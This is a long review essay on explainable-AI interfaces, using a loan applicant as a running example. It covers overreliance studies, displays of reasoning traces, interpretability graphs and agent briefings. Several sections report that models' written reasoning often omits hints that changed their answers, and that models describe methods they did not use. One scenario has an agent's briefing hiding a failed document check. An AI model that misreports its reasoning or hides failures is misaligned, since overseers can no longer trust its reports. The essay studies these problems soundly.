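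Accuracy rose when the interface showed how confident the AI and the user each were, and this design was among the lightest of the six to read. Asking people for their own feedback, or having the AI ask them questions, brought no detectable gain. The paper is inconsistent about the remaining designs. Written explanations improved accuracy according to the abstract, but visual ones did according to the results section. The study had 18 people per design, who answered each question three times in the same order, so it provides little evidence about small differences.

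Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer an account that makes sense of many of these results. They argue that overreliance is a choice, usually an unconscious one, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by checking. By this account, an explanation helps only if checking with it takes much less effort than doing the task alone. Forcing also fits the account, since it changes how much effort each strategy takes.

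Five experiments with 731 people tested whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, but not in small and medium ones, because people could solve those themselves with little more effort than checking the path. Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to check or when correct answers paid more.

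The maze result gives only limited support for explanation in general. A path that avoids every wall proves that the exit is right, but a loan officer could check every row of Ms A's table of contributions and learn only that the bank added up correctly, not whether she would repay. Making an explanation easier to check helps when it contains something that would look wrong if the answer were wrong. For a loan, that would be the facts the bank holds about her, such as a debt ratio that doesn't match her statements, so the officer's screen should show those facts beside their sources.

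The account also explains why the same page can suit Ms A but not the officer. Reading it could help her get a loan, while the officer may have 40 more cases to get through that day.

### Three objections to adaptive screens

People learn where things are on a page, so if the officer's page rearranges itself whenever the software updates its model of the officer, the officer has to find everything again at the start of each case. Wexler and colleagues had to replace a display in the What-If Tool because it moved constantly and confused users. A designer can avoid most of this by changing only the amount of text, leaving everything in its place, and making changes only between cases. In the larger exercise experiment, people whose help varied from question to question did not rate the task as significantly less enjoyable or more demanding than people who always got the same kind. That is encouraging,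 but they used the system for only about 15 minutes.

The software can also guess wrong. Buçinca and colleagues sorted people into two groups with four questions and a cut at the midpoint, so someone just above the cut got the policy for people far above it. The label may not be worth collecting, since Cau and Spano found no difference between the groups when explanations were in plain view. A bank would also have trouble defending a file that marked customers as reluctant to think. Ms A's goal is easier to find out than her personality. The bank could ask whether she wants to understand the decision, challenge it or apply again. If it is still unsure how much she knows, it should give more guidance, because too much would take an expert only a few extra seconds, while too little may leave a beginner unable to understand the explanation.

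The hardest objection to letting the system choose is that it can be unfair, because people who receive the same decision may get unequal chances of overturning it. Suppose a Mr B has the same figures as Ms A, and a clerk has wrongly recorded a missed payment for both. The software classes him as someone who likes detail and shows him all six rows, where he spots the error. It classes her as someone who doesn't and shows her one sentence about debt, so she is less likely to find the error.

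Defenders of adaptation can answer that a uniform page is unequal too, because people who enjoy mental effort get more out of it. Buçinca and colleagues suggested in 2021 that stricter forcing might suit people with a low need for cognition, which would narrow the gap by treating the groups differently. That is a fair point about understanding, but it doesn't justify giving people different facts. The bank could show every applicant the verdict, the data it used about them, the main reasons and the route to an appeal, and let the software adapt only the background, the wording and the worked examples. A "show me everything" button would not be enough by itself, since the applicants who most need it may not press it.

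## How do these interfaces work for large language models?

Ms A's explanation had six rows, and the bank had to decide how many to show on the first screen. With a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, there is far more to leave out. Many of these models generate a long passage of working before they answer. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement in which one small model averaged more than 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on mathematics questions. The model's internal calculations are longer still. If the model works as an agent, carrying out a task for hours with little supervision, it also leaves a log of every file it opened and every message it sent.

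Nobody reads all of this, so designers use progressive disclosure.

| Material | First layer | Beneath it | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | A short summary | The steps, or a longer summary | Doubts, and influences that the text never included |
| Internal computation | A diagram with a few labelled boxes | A graph with hundreds of nodes | Whatever the method cannot trace |
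| An agent's record | The result and any requests for approval | The full log | Failures along the way |

### Behind the triangle

Developers train reasoning models to generate intermediate steps before answering because this improves the answers. The text of these steps is called a "chain of thought" or "reasoning trace". Users often read it as an explanation, although that was not its original purpose.

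Chat products usually hide this text behind a small triangle, a control that Nielsen traces to Apple's software of the 1990s. Clicking it rarely shows the full trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary. DeepSeek-R1 is one of the few models whose complete trace users can see. In most products, then, even the bottom layer is a summary, and users have nothing to check it against, whereas Ms A could at least multiply 0.7 by 20.

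There is still a good argument for summarising. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), groups of 25 people read five questions with answers and one kind of reasoning. People who read DeepSeek-R1's full traces rated the mental demand at 4.65 out of 5 and their frustration at 4.58. People who read summaries of the same traces, in under 100 words, gave ratings of 2.87 and 2.04. However, the full traces were the best training material for three of the four smaller models in the study.

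Of the 16 regular chatbot users in the *Interactive Reasoning* study (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 11 said they rarely or never reviewed a model's reasoning.

Palod and colleagues tested whether the reasoning helps people who do read it. They showed high-school graduates a model's answers to science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different beside the answer.

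| What people saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures fit this conclusion for the one-sided argument, the only version that led people to accept more wrong answers than the answer alone did. The figures don't fit it for the full trace, since people accepted the same share of wrong answers with the trace as without it, and recognised more of the right ones. The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest among people who saw no explanation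 (47.3%, against 41.9% with the trace).

People did best on wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, seven percentage points better than when they saw only the answer. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap could be due to chance.

People were also poor judges of which text showed how the AI reached its answer. They rated the argument for the answer as helpful in 83% of cases and the full trace in only 56.5%. A different model wrote the argument afterwards, so it could not have been a record of the first model's reasoning.

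### Making the steps easier to check

When the reasoning is short, plain text may be hard to improve on. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people from university classes looked for planted errors in reasoning shown in six formats. With ordinary step-by-step text, they found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct versions. With a format that stated a plan and then carried it out, the rates were 57.1% and 19.2%. Slightly more people preferred the plan format overall (13, against 11 for the step-by-step text).

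These traces averaged fewer than four steps, so the study has little bearing on a trace of several thousand words. Each person also saw all six versions of the same problem, some with an error and some without, and could have spotted a mistake by comparing them.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, seem to have found the opposite, since plain text did worst. In their study, 125 students checked solutions to school arithmetic problems, either as plain text or in one of three interactive displays. Students did best with a graph that had a node for each quantity and a line for each operation, which they stepped through with buttons. They found the faulty step 85.2% of the time with the graph and 66.1% with plain text. They were also a few seconds faster with the graph, but that difference was not significant.

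The two results are compatible because Lim and colleagues changed the text itself, by prompting the model for different styles of reasoning, while Zhou and colleagues changed only how the screen showed the same steps. Zhou and colleagues' change is closer to reducing extraneous load.

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who always pressed "incorrect" would have scored 90% on judging correctness, higher than any group's score. Finding the faulty step is therefore the better measure. The paper also reports the same test statistic for three different outcomes, which is probably a copying mistake.

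Felder and colleagues' system, ReTrace, handles longer traces. A second language model sorts the trace into four phases: defining the problem, a first solution, checking and refining, and the final answer. The screen shows a one-sentence summary of each phase. Clicking a summary opens smaller parts with their own summaries, and clicking again opens the original text.

Eighteen people used plain text and two versions of this display. One participant compared the plain text to "a book without chapters". The version with a block for each phase lowered their median NASA-TLX workload score from 20.5 to 12.5. The timeline version lowered it to 15, which was not a significant change. Neither version saved a significant amount of time.

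The display also made it easy to see how much of a trace consisted of checking. In the trace for a question about the number of years between a truce that ended in 1410 and a peace treaty of 1422, 88% of the steps were checks and refinements. But people judged whether the answers were right almost equally well with every version (16 or 17 out of 18), because the questions were easy. The study shows that layers help people describe a long trace, but not that they help people catch errors in one.

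Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) designed ReasonDiag, the system in *When the Chain Breaks*, to catch errors. Its top layer is a line with a mark for each reasoning step, and red arcs connect each suspected error to the later steps that depend on it. Section summaries and the full text appear below. The system identifies suspected errors by searching the web for evidence on factual claims and testing whether each conclusion follows from its premises.

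On 13 hand-checked traces, this software found about 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of its warnings were right. The researchers accept the false alarms because a missed error could send users back to searching the whole trace. The 16 people who tried ReasonDiag gave it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but nobody did the same task without it for comparison.

One of these users tracked a baseball statistic that first appeared in the trace with the words "but I'm not sure". Later steps treated it as settled, without any new evidence. A summary of this trace would probably have kept the statistic and left out the doubt.

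### Editing the reasoning

Pang and colleagues built Hippo, a prototype that lets users change a model's reasoning as well as read it. A second model splits a reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1 into topics and subtopics, which appear as a growing tree. In the paper's example, someone asks where to travel for spring break, and the trace covers beaches, budgets and kinds of traveller. The user can edit, delete, add or regenerate nodes. Where the trace contains a guess about the user, such as how much money they have, Hippo pauses the tree and shows the user a question. It then inserts the edited reasoning into the model's input, and the model generates its answer from that.

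Each of the 16 users worked through one personal dilemma with Hippo and another with plain text that they could also edit.

| Average rating (out of 7) | Editable text | Hippo |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 |
| Satisfaction with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 |
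| Caution when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 |

Only the first three differences in the table were statistically significant, and with so few people the study could easily have missed smaller ones. Users rarely edited anything unless a question prompted them, which suggests the questions had more effect than the editing tools. One user thought less of the model because it needed confirmation so often. Nobody collapsed a branch while the tree was growing, and only three people did so afterwards.

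A similar system, *Vis-CoT* (2025), turns a model's reasoning into a graph in which users can delete faulty steps and add their own premises. It raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 24 percentage points over versions that allowed no intervention. That gain is for the person and the model together, so some of it presumably comes from what the person already knew.

An editable tree would be useful to Ms A if a language model were advising her on how to get a loan. For example, she could delete a branch that assumed she owned a house. But if the bank's own system had refused her, she would need to know how it had reached that decision, and she could not learn that by rewriting the text.

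### Does the text match what the model did?

All these interfaces organise text, but even well-organised text can leave out the reason for an answer. Researchers usually test for this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is C. If the answer changes to C, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning contains any mention of it.

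Anthropic researchers ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning included it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so longer reasoning is not necessarily more complete.

Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a later DeepSeek model had the highest. A model's training method and family predicted its rate better than its size did.

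In a simple keyword search, Young found words acknowledging the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Users who read only the answer would usually not know that a hint was involved, though they could often learn this from the reasoning. This is a good reason to keep the reasoning available, and it suggests that showing a summary instead is risky, since the summary could leave out the same words.

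The measured faithfulness of these texts depends on the test and the scoring method. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 39% on another test. DeepSeek's ordinary model, which lacks the reasoning training, did so 7% of the time. When Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates spanned 12.9 percentage points. Comparisons within one study are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

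The problem also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the question is reversed, with a plausible argument each time. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

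Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's account of its own output should not be called an explanation. When a user asks why a model gave an answer, the model runs again and predicts a likely continuation of the conversation, one token at a time. This second run does not look up the weights, training data or internal activity behind the first answer, so its output cannot report them. Sarkar calls this output an "exoplanation" because it stands outside the process it seems to describe.

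His example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real. It answered yes, but that answer had no better basis than its first output.

The argument is strongest for explanations that come after the answer. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and is part of the input the model uses to generate it. The trace can therefore be a cause of the answer, which is why Hippo's users can change the outcome by editing the trace. The hint tests show that the answer can have other causes too. Because a hint is in the prompt, the model can process it again and could report it correctly without any access to its own workings. This makes high scores on these tests weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they appear.

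Sarkar would keep these texts, but he suggests that a chatbot should answer a request for an explanation with a disclaimer, followed by arguments for and against its earlier output to help the user think. Palod and colleagues' two-sided version is similar. Sarkar also recommends evidence from outside the model, such as links to sources, which the user can check.

### Tracing the computation

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, on a method for examining what happens inside a model as it generates text. The method produces an attribution graph, a map of how one prompt led to one output. In an example from the second paper, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin".

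1. **Find units that people can name.** A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers train a second network to reproduce the model's calculations with a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at once. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.
2. **Make the nodes.** Every feature that is active on the prompt becomes a node, as do the words of the prompt and the likeliest next words. Additional error nodes stand for whatever the second network failed to reproduce.
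3. **Draw the edges.** An edge shows how much one node directly contributes to another. The researchers hold attention fixed, the mechanism that moves information between words, so that the contributions are simple sums. Apart from a constant, the edges into a node add up to its activity, much as Ms A's rows take the average of 62 down to 46.
4. **Prune.** Software removes the nodes and edges that matter little to the output. This cuts the number of nodes about tenfold, but hundreds of nodes and thousands of edges can remain.
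5. **Group by hand.** A researcher reads the text passages that activate each feature, gives it a label and merges related features into one box. The result for the Dallas sentence is a small diagram in which "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "say a capital" lead to "Austin".

Users see the diagram first and can explore the remaining detail in an interactive viewer. Clicking a node shows its incoming and outgoing edges and the passages that activate it. Users can also pin nodes and build their own groups. The researchers also tested the diagram by intervening in the model, as users of SemanticLens can with images. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento.

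The researchers report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for a prompt of a few dozen words, a person needed a few hours to understand the graph. The published examples are successes, so they make the typical graph look better than it is. Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph cannot explain why the model drew on one word rather than another. The grouping of features into boxes also depends on one person's judgement.

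Where the method works, researchers can use it to check a model's written explanation. For 36 + 59, one path in the graph approximated the sum and another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. This mismatch is a clear example of Sarkar's point.

Anthropic released tools in May 2025 that compute and prune these graphs automatically for some smaller public models, with a viewer on the website Neuronpedia. Language models can also write the labels. In a method OpenAI published in 2023, GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what they had in common. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activity on other text. Each description was scored by how well the predictions matched the actual activity, and most scores were low.

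Later work trains a language model to answer ordinary questions about another model's internal activity, which would spare people hours of reading graphs. Unlike Sarkar's exoplanations, the answers start from that activity. But they are still fluent text that may be wrong, so users need some way to test them, as the California swap tested the diagram.

### What an agent did overnight

Suppose Ms A's bank gives an agent 40 appeals to review overnight. By morning, the log has several hundred entries, and a loan officer has a few minutes to review it. For such cases, Nielsen proposes showing the outcome on the first screen, together with any action that needs approval, such as spending money, emailing a person or deleting files, and keeping the full log one click away. He thinks an agent that narrates all 60 of its steps is as unusable as a settings screen with 60 switches, and an agent that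 hides its log is untrustworthy.

Nielsen also recommends showing users different information before, during and after a long run. Before the start, the user should see how long the run may take, what it may cost and what the agent will not do. His example is a marketing job with a window of 6 to 10 hours, a limit of $220 and a promise not to email any customers. During the run, the agent should interrupt only when it cannot continue. Progress reports should describe what the work has established ("rejected the initial hypothesis after the first 50 papers"), not the latest file download. Afterwards, a returning user should be able to grasp the status, spending and pending decisions within 30 seconds, which Nielsen calls the briefing test.

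This is sensible advice, but Nielsen reports no experiment on agents, and his test measures only whether a briefing is quick to absorb, so a wrong briefing can pass it. He expects agents on week-long runs to choose for themselves what to bring to people's attention, with the design guidelines as their instructions, so the summary would come from the system the reader is supposed to be checking.

If the agent could not open Ms A's corrected bank statement and used the old debt ratio of 45%, the log would contain the failed attempt, but the briefing might just list her among the refusals the agent had confirmed. Instructing the agent to follow Nielsen's guideline against hiding bad news would probably help, but it would not guarantee that the briefing mentions the failure. Young found a gap between the reasoning texts and the final answers, which is a reason for doubt.

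A safer design would have ordinary software write part of the briefing from the log. The software could count the documents that failed to open, the cases the agent decided without them and the money the agent spent, much as TalkToModel inserts computed numbers into prepared sentences. Each claim the agent writes itself could link to the log entries behind it. These links matter more for a judgement, such as the claim that the agent "rejected the initial hypothesis", than for a list of downloads.

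Automatic error checkers could also search the log, but they would need to be more precise than ReasonDiag's. With the same precision and recall, a checker would give about 52 warnings for a log with 20 real errors. Sixteen of the warnings would be correct, and four errors would go unnoticed. Users would still have much less to read than several hundred entries.

Nielsen's advice on uncertainty is harder to accept. He would show the answer first and the error bars only on request, although his own rule is that risks belong on the first level. The agent decided three cases without a key document, which is a risk for the officer, so the first screen should say this and name the three applicants.

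## How can a study show that people have taken an explanation in?

To find out what people have taken in from an explanation, researchers ask them how they liked it and how well they think they understood it. They also test people with questions, time them, log their clicks and observe their decisions. These measures often give conflicting results, so a study's conclusion about an explanation can depend on which ones the researchers chose.

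### Did people like it?

Robert Hoffman and colleagues included a questionnaire called the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). People rate on a five-point scale how much they agree with eight statements, such as that the explanation is satisfying, that it seems complete, and that it lets them judge when to trust the tool. Researchers still use it, for example in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025).

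Some of these statements ask for a judgement that the reader can't make. If Ms A's letter mentions only her debt, she can't know that her missed payments lost her nine points, and she may well call the explanation complete. Beginners seem especially prone to this. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, cites work in which AI novices gained less from explanations than experts did but were more likely to feel satisfied without good reason.

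In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether satisfaction ratings can distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one. Their 189 participants chose the best age for fictional people to start drawing Social Security, the US public pension. After each of ten practice rounds, everyone saw the right answer. One group saw nothing else, one also got a useful explanation, and one got an explanation with no new information. When the right answer was 70, the useful explanation was that a person with a long life ahead gains from higher monthly payments, and the empty one was that filing at 70 would bring this person the most money.

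On a test without any help, people who had read useful explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read empty explanations and 2.87 years for those who had read none. Yet the two groups that read explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent.

The result is a good reason not to rely on satisfaction alone, but some ratings were informative. People who said that the explanations had helped them tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32), while satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (−0.07). Asking "Did this help you?" therefore seems better than asking "Did you enjoy this?", although a correlation of −0.32 leaves most of the differences in error between people unexplained. The ratings may also reflect how well people thought they were doing rather than how good the explanation was.

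### Why do people think they understand?

Asking people directly how well they understand runs into the illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure:

1. People rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener.
2. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them.
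3. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
4. They rated their understanding of those things again.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain than before. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found this illusion of understanding again for devices in three studies with 607 people in total.

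Part of the reason is that people mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how they work together. Ms A can list the six facts the bank uses, and that may feel like knowing how the bank scores people. It's also hard to say what a full understanding would look like. Ms A can't check whether she has missed something about a credit score the way she can check whether she knows the capital of France. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people asked how a device works may also answer an easier question, whether they could use it. Ms A might therefore report a good understanding because she knows she should pay off some debt, even though the researcher was asking how the score works.

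An explanation that stays on the screen may add to the illusion of understanding. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, one cause of this illusion may be that people believe they already know whatever they could easily look up.

A drop in self-ratings is an imperfect measure of the illusion, though. In the three experiments of *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who tried to explain one thing, such as a zipper, then rated their knowledge of unrelated things, such as how snow forms, lower than before. Thinking about zippers can't have shown them a gap in their knowledge of snow. Trying to explain anything may make people more modest, so a researcher also needs a test with right answers.

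*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) combined self-ratings with such a test. Participants played private lenders, as in the SHAPRap study, and saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests with a predicted risk of default for each. Shading showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants could load other requests or invent their own. A moderator guided 40 participants through the study by video call, and another 107 took part online by themselves.

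| When people rated their understanding (out of 7) | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | (skipped) | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions, and random guessing would get 1.86 right on average. People with a moderator averaged 2.85 and people online 2.66. The online group's confidence hardly changed until they saw their results, when 67% lowered their rating. The moderated group had spent nearly ten minutes exploring the explanations, compared with less than four online, and 48% of them lowered their rating as soon as they had to write down how the model behaved.

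This is the most direct evidence of the illusion in explainable AI, but the test was hard. Six questions required people to place a loan's risk in one of five bands, such as 0–20%. Someone can know which facts matter most, which earns a 4 on the rating scale, and still pick the wrong band. On average, people missed by only a little over one band, compared with 1.7 bands for guessing. Some of the final drop may therefore be disappointment with a low mark. Everyone who took the test had seen explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations taught them.

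### Questions with right answers

Objective understanding can mean several things, and each needs its own kind of question. These examples are for Ms A's bank and use the original model without the extra penalty.

| What the question tests | Sample question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting an output | An applicant is average in everything except a debt ratio of 35%. Will the bank lend? | No, the score is 55 |
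| Comparing cases | Who scores higher: an otherwise average applicant with a debt ratio of 30%, or one with Ms A's payment record? | The first, by 58.5 to 53 |
| Finding a change that flips the result | What is the highest debt ratio at which Ms A would have got the loan? | 25% |
| Knowing the limits | Will a ratio of 25% be enough next year? | Nobody can tell from the explanation |
| Making a decision | Ms A's bank statements show a debt ratio of 25%, not 45%. Should the officer confirm the refusal? | No, the bank used a wrong figure |

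If the bank's letter already contains the 25%, Ms A can answer the third question by copying it. A better test would use an applicant she hasn't seen. Anik and Bunt similarly point out that comprehension questions can end up measuring how carefully people read. They suggest asking about the key limitations instead of testing recall, and comparing people's confidence with their accuracy.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) gives a strong reason to ask people about what an explanation leaves open. Its participants read four kinds of explanation and answered questions about what each one stated and what it didn't. They found an explanation easiest to understand when they had grasped the stated information but misjudged what was left open. A study that asked only about the stated information, or only about ease of understanding, would have ranked those explanations highest.

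### Predicting the AI and deciding a case

A proxy task is a simplified stand-in for the real one. In explainable AI, it usually means asking people to predict the AI's decision, when in practice they would make a decision themselves. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on both versions, using the same 24 photographs of meals. In one experiment, 183 people predicted whether a simulated AI would say that a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time.

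Each person who got explanations saw two kinds. One showed four similar meals whose fat content the AI knew, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

| Result | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding for themselves: preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
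| Deciding for themselves: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding for themselves: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed when they had to decide for themselves instead of predicting the AI's decision. They then preferred and trusted the kind of explanation that left them worse at catching the AI's errors. The researchers suggest that predicting an AI's decision forces people to study its explanation, while someone judging a meal can just glance at the explanation.

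They conclude that neither proxy tasks nor preferences predict how well people will do. The claim about preferences is well supported. The evidence on proxy tasks is less clear, because people doing the proxy task happened to prefer the explanation that worked better against errors, and their accuracy favoured neither explanation. The apartment experiments are stronger evidence against proxy tasks, since showing people the model's weights made them better at predicting its output but worse at correcting it.

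Another 11 people did the decision task while saying their thoughts aloud, a standard way of testing interfaces. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the proxy task had. Thinking aloud apparently made them consider the explanations more carefully, so researchers who want to know how much attention people normally pay should not ask them to do it. Chromik and colleagues asked only six of their 40 moderated participants to think aloud, partly for this reason.

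Measuring decisions by accuracy alone can hide overreliance. Suppose the bank's model is right about 80 of 100 applications. An officer who always agrees with it gets 80 right. A second officer who accepts 70 of the 80 correct recommendations and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones also gets 80 right, but only the second is judging the applications. A study has to report separately how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice, which is possible only if the AI makes some mistakes.

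### Effort, time and clicks

Workload questionnaires such as the NASA-TLX measure how much effort an explanation takes, not how well people understood it. A low score could mean that the explanation was clear or that people barely looked at it. Response time is just as ambiguous, because someone who spends a minute on one screen might be studying it carefully or might be confused. Both measures are more useful alongside a test score. If two groups of applicants see different explanations of a bank's model and do equally well on questions about it, but one group finishes in half the time with less effort, the bank has a good reason to choose that group's explanation.

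A researcher can't tell from interaction logs whether a user was curious or lost, but can sometimes tell that the user didn't take an explanation in. If Ms A never opened the table of six contributions, she can't have learned anything from it.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose the bank wants to know whether sliders teach applicants more than a letter does. Sliders also show scores that a letter doesn't contain, so comparing the two raises the problem of unequal information, which Kölmel and colleagues only partly solved.

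One solution is to pair participants. One person explores freely with sliders while the software records every setting and score. A partner then sees the same settings and scores in the same order, but can't control them. Because both had the same information, any difference in their test scores has to come from control of the sliders. Following somebody else's train of thought puts the partner at a disadvantage, so a third group should get the most useful scores on a printed page, as in a test of guided exploration.

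A study also needs to vary content and delivery separately, as Anik and Bunt did with their four versions. If it compared only a long page with a short one that had a "more" button, it couldn't show whether the length or the button made the difference.

The questions must also have the right difficulty. If most people get nearly everything right, a better explanation can't raise scores much. Questions can also be so hard that almost everyone is guessing, which was nearly the case in the test by Chromik and colleagues. A small pilot study can help researchers choose questions on which the average score is about halfway between chance and perfect.

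If a study makes the AI wrong in one case out of four, participants will soon become wary, whereas a bank's model might make an obvious mistake in one case out of twenty. At that rate, a loan officer would have to review 120 applications to see six errors, the number that Buçinca and colleagues included in 24 meals. Researchers can keep the error rate high to save time, but then they probably underestimate how much people would rely on a system that is usually right.

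Few of these studies gave people time to form habits. An officer may read every row of the table on Monday and only the verdict three weeks later. Applicants don't use the page daily, but they have to remember what they learned from it until they can apply again. A useful experiment would follow officers for several weeks, planting occasional errors, and test applicants again after a month without showing them the explanation.

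### How many people are enough?

A study can do all this and still miss a real effect because it has too few participants. Researchers express the size of an effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 counts as a medium effect. The number of people needed in each of two groups is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from setting the study's power, its chance of detecting the effect if it exists, at 80%. For d = 0.5, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.25, or about 63, and a small correction raises this to 64 people per group. The next table also shows how often a study with 21 people per group, about the size of Kölmel and colleagues' groups, would detect each effect.

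| True effect (d) | People needed per group for 80% power | Chance of detecting it with 21 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21 | about 80% |
| 0.5 | 64 | about 35% |
| 0.3 | 176 | about 15% |
| 0.2 | 394 | about 10% |

Suppose applicants answer ten questions about the bank's model and the standard deviation of their scores is two. A medium effect is then one extra correct answer. With 21 people per group, the bank could reliably detect only improvements of about 1.8 answers or more. If people without the sliders averaged 7.7, those with sliders would have to average about 9.5.

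So a study of this size that finds no significant difference rules out only a very large benefit. It would miss a medium effect about two times in three. Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 21 people per group, a difference has to be at least 0.62 standard deviations to be significant, so if the true effect is 0.5, every significant result will overstate it.

Some claims need far more people than the numbers in the table. The main argument for progressive disclosure is that it reduces load when an explanation is long, but probably not when it is already short. To test this, researchers have to compare the button's benefit for long explanations with its benefit for short ones, and the uncertainty in both adds up. If the button had a medium effect on long explanations and none on short ones, they would need about 126 people for each of the four versions, or around 500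 in total, compared with the 32 that Anik and Bunt had.

A study needs fewer people if each person sees both versions, since everybody serves as their own comparison. If people's scores on the two versions correlate at 0.5, the study can detect a medium effect with about 34 people in total, instead of 128. But somebody who has worked out the bank's model from the sliders can't forget it before reading the letter, so this design suits ratings of effort better than tests of understanding.

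Researchers who want to show that two explanations work equally well should test for that directly. In an equivalence test, they decide beforehand on the largest difference they would consider negligible, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Shymanski and colleagues did this, so they could conclude that empty explanations were no better than none, not just that they had found no difference. Their margin for test errors was half a year, so wide that the average gap of 0.35 years between useful explanations and none would also have counted as negligible. To show that two versions differ by less than half a standard deviation, researchers need about 70 people per group, even if the versions are equally good.

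### What researchers measure in practice

Two surveys show that the field is far from this kind of experiment. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* covers 53 publications from 2000 to May 2022, all from the ACM Digital Library. Researchers had people evaluate the finished system in 85% of them, but studied users' needs before building it in only 28%. About 60% measured general qualities such as trust, satisfaction or effectiveness. Around 36% measured how well people understood or learned the system, and 30% measured what they could do with it, mostly whether they completed a task.

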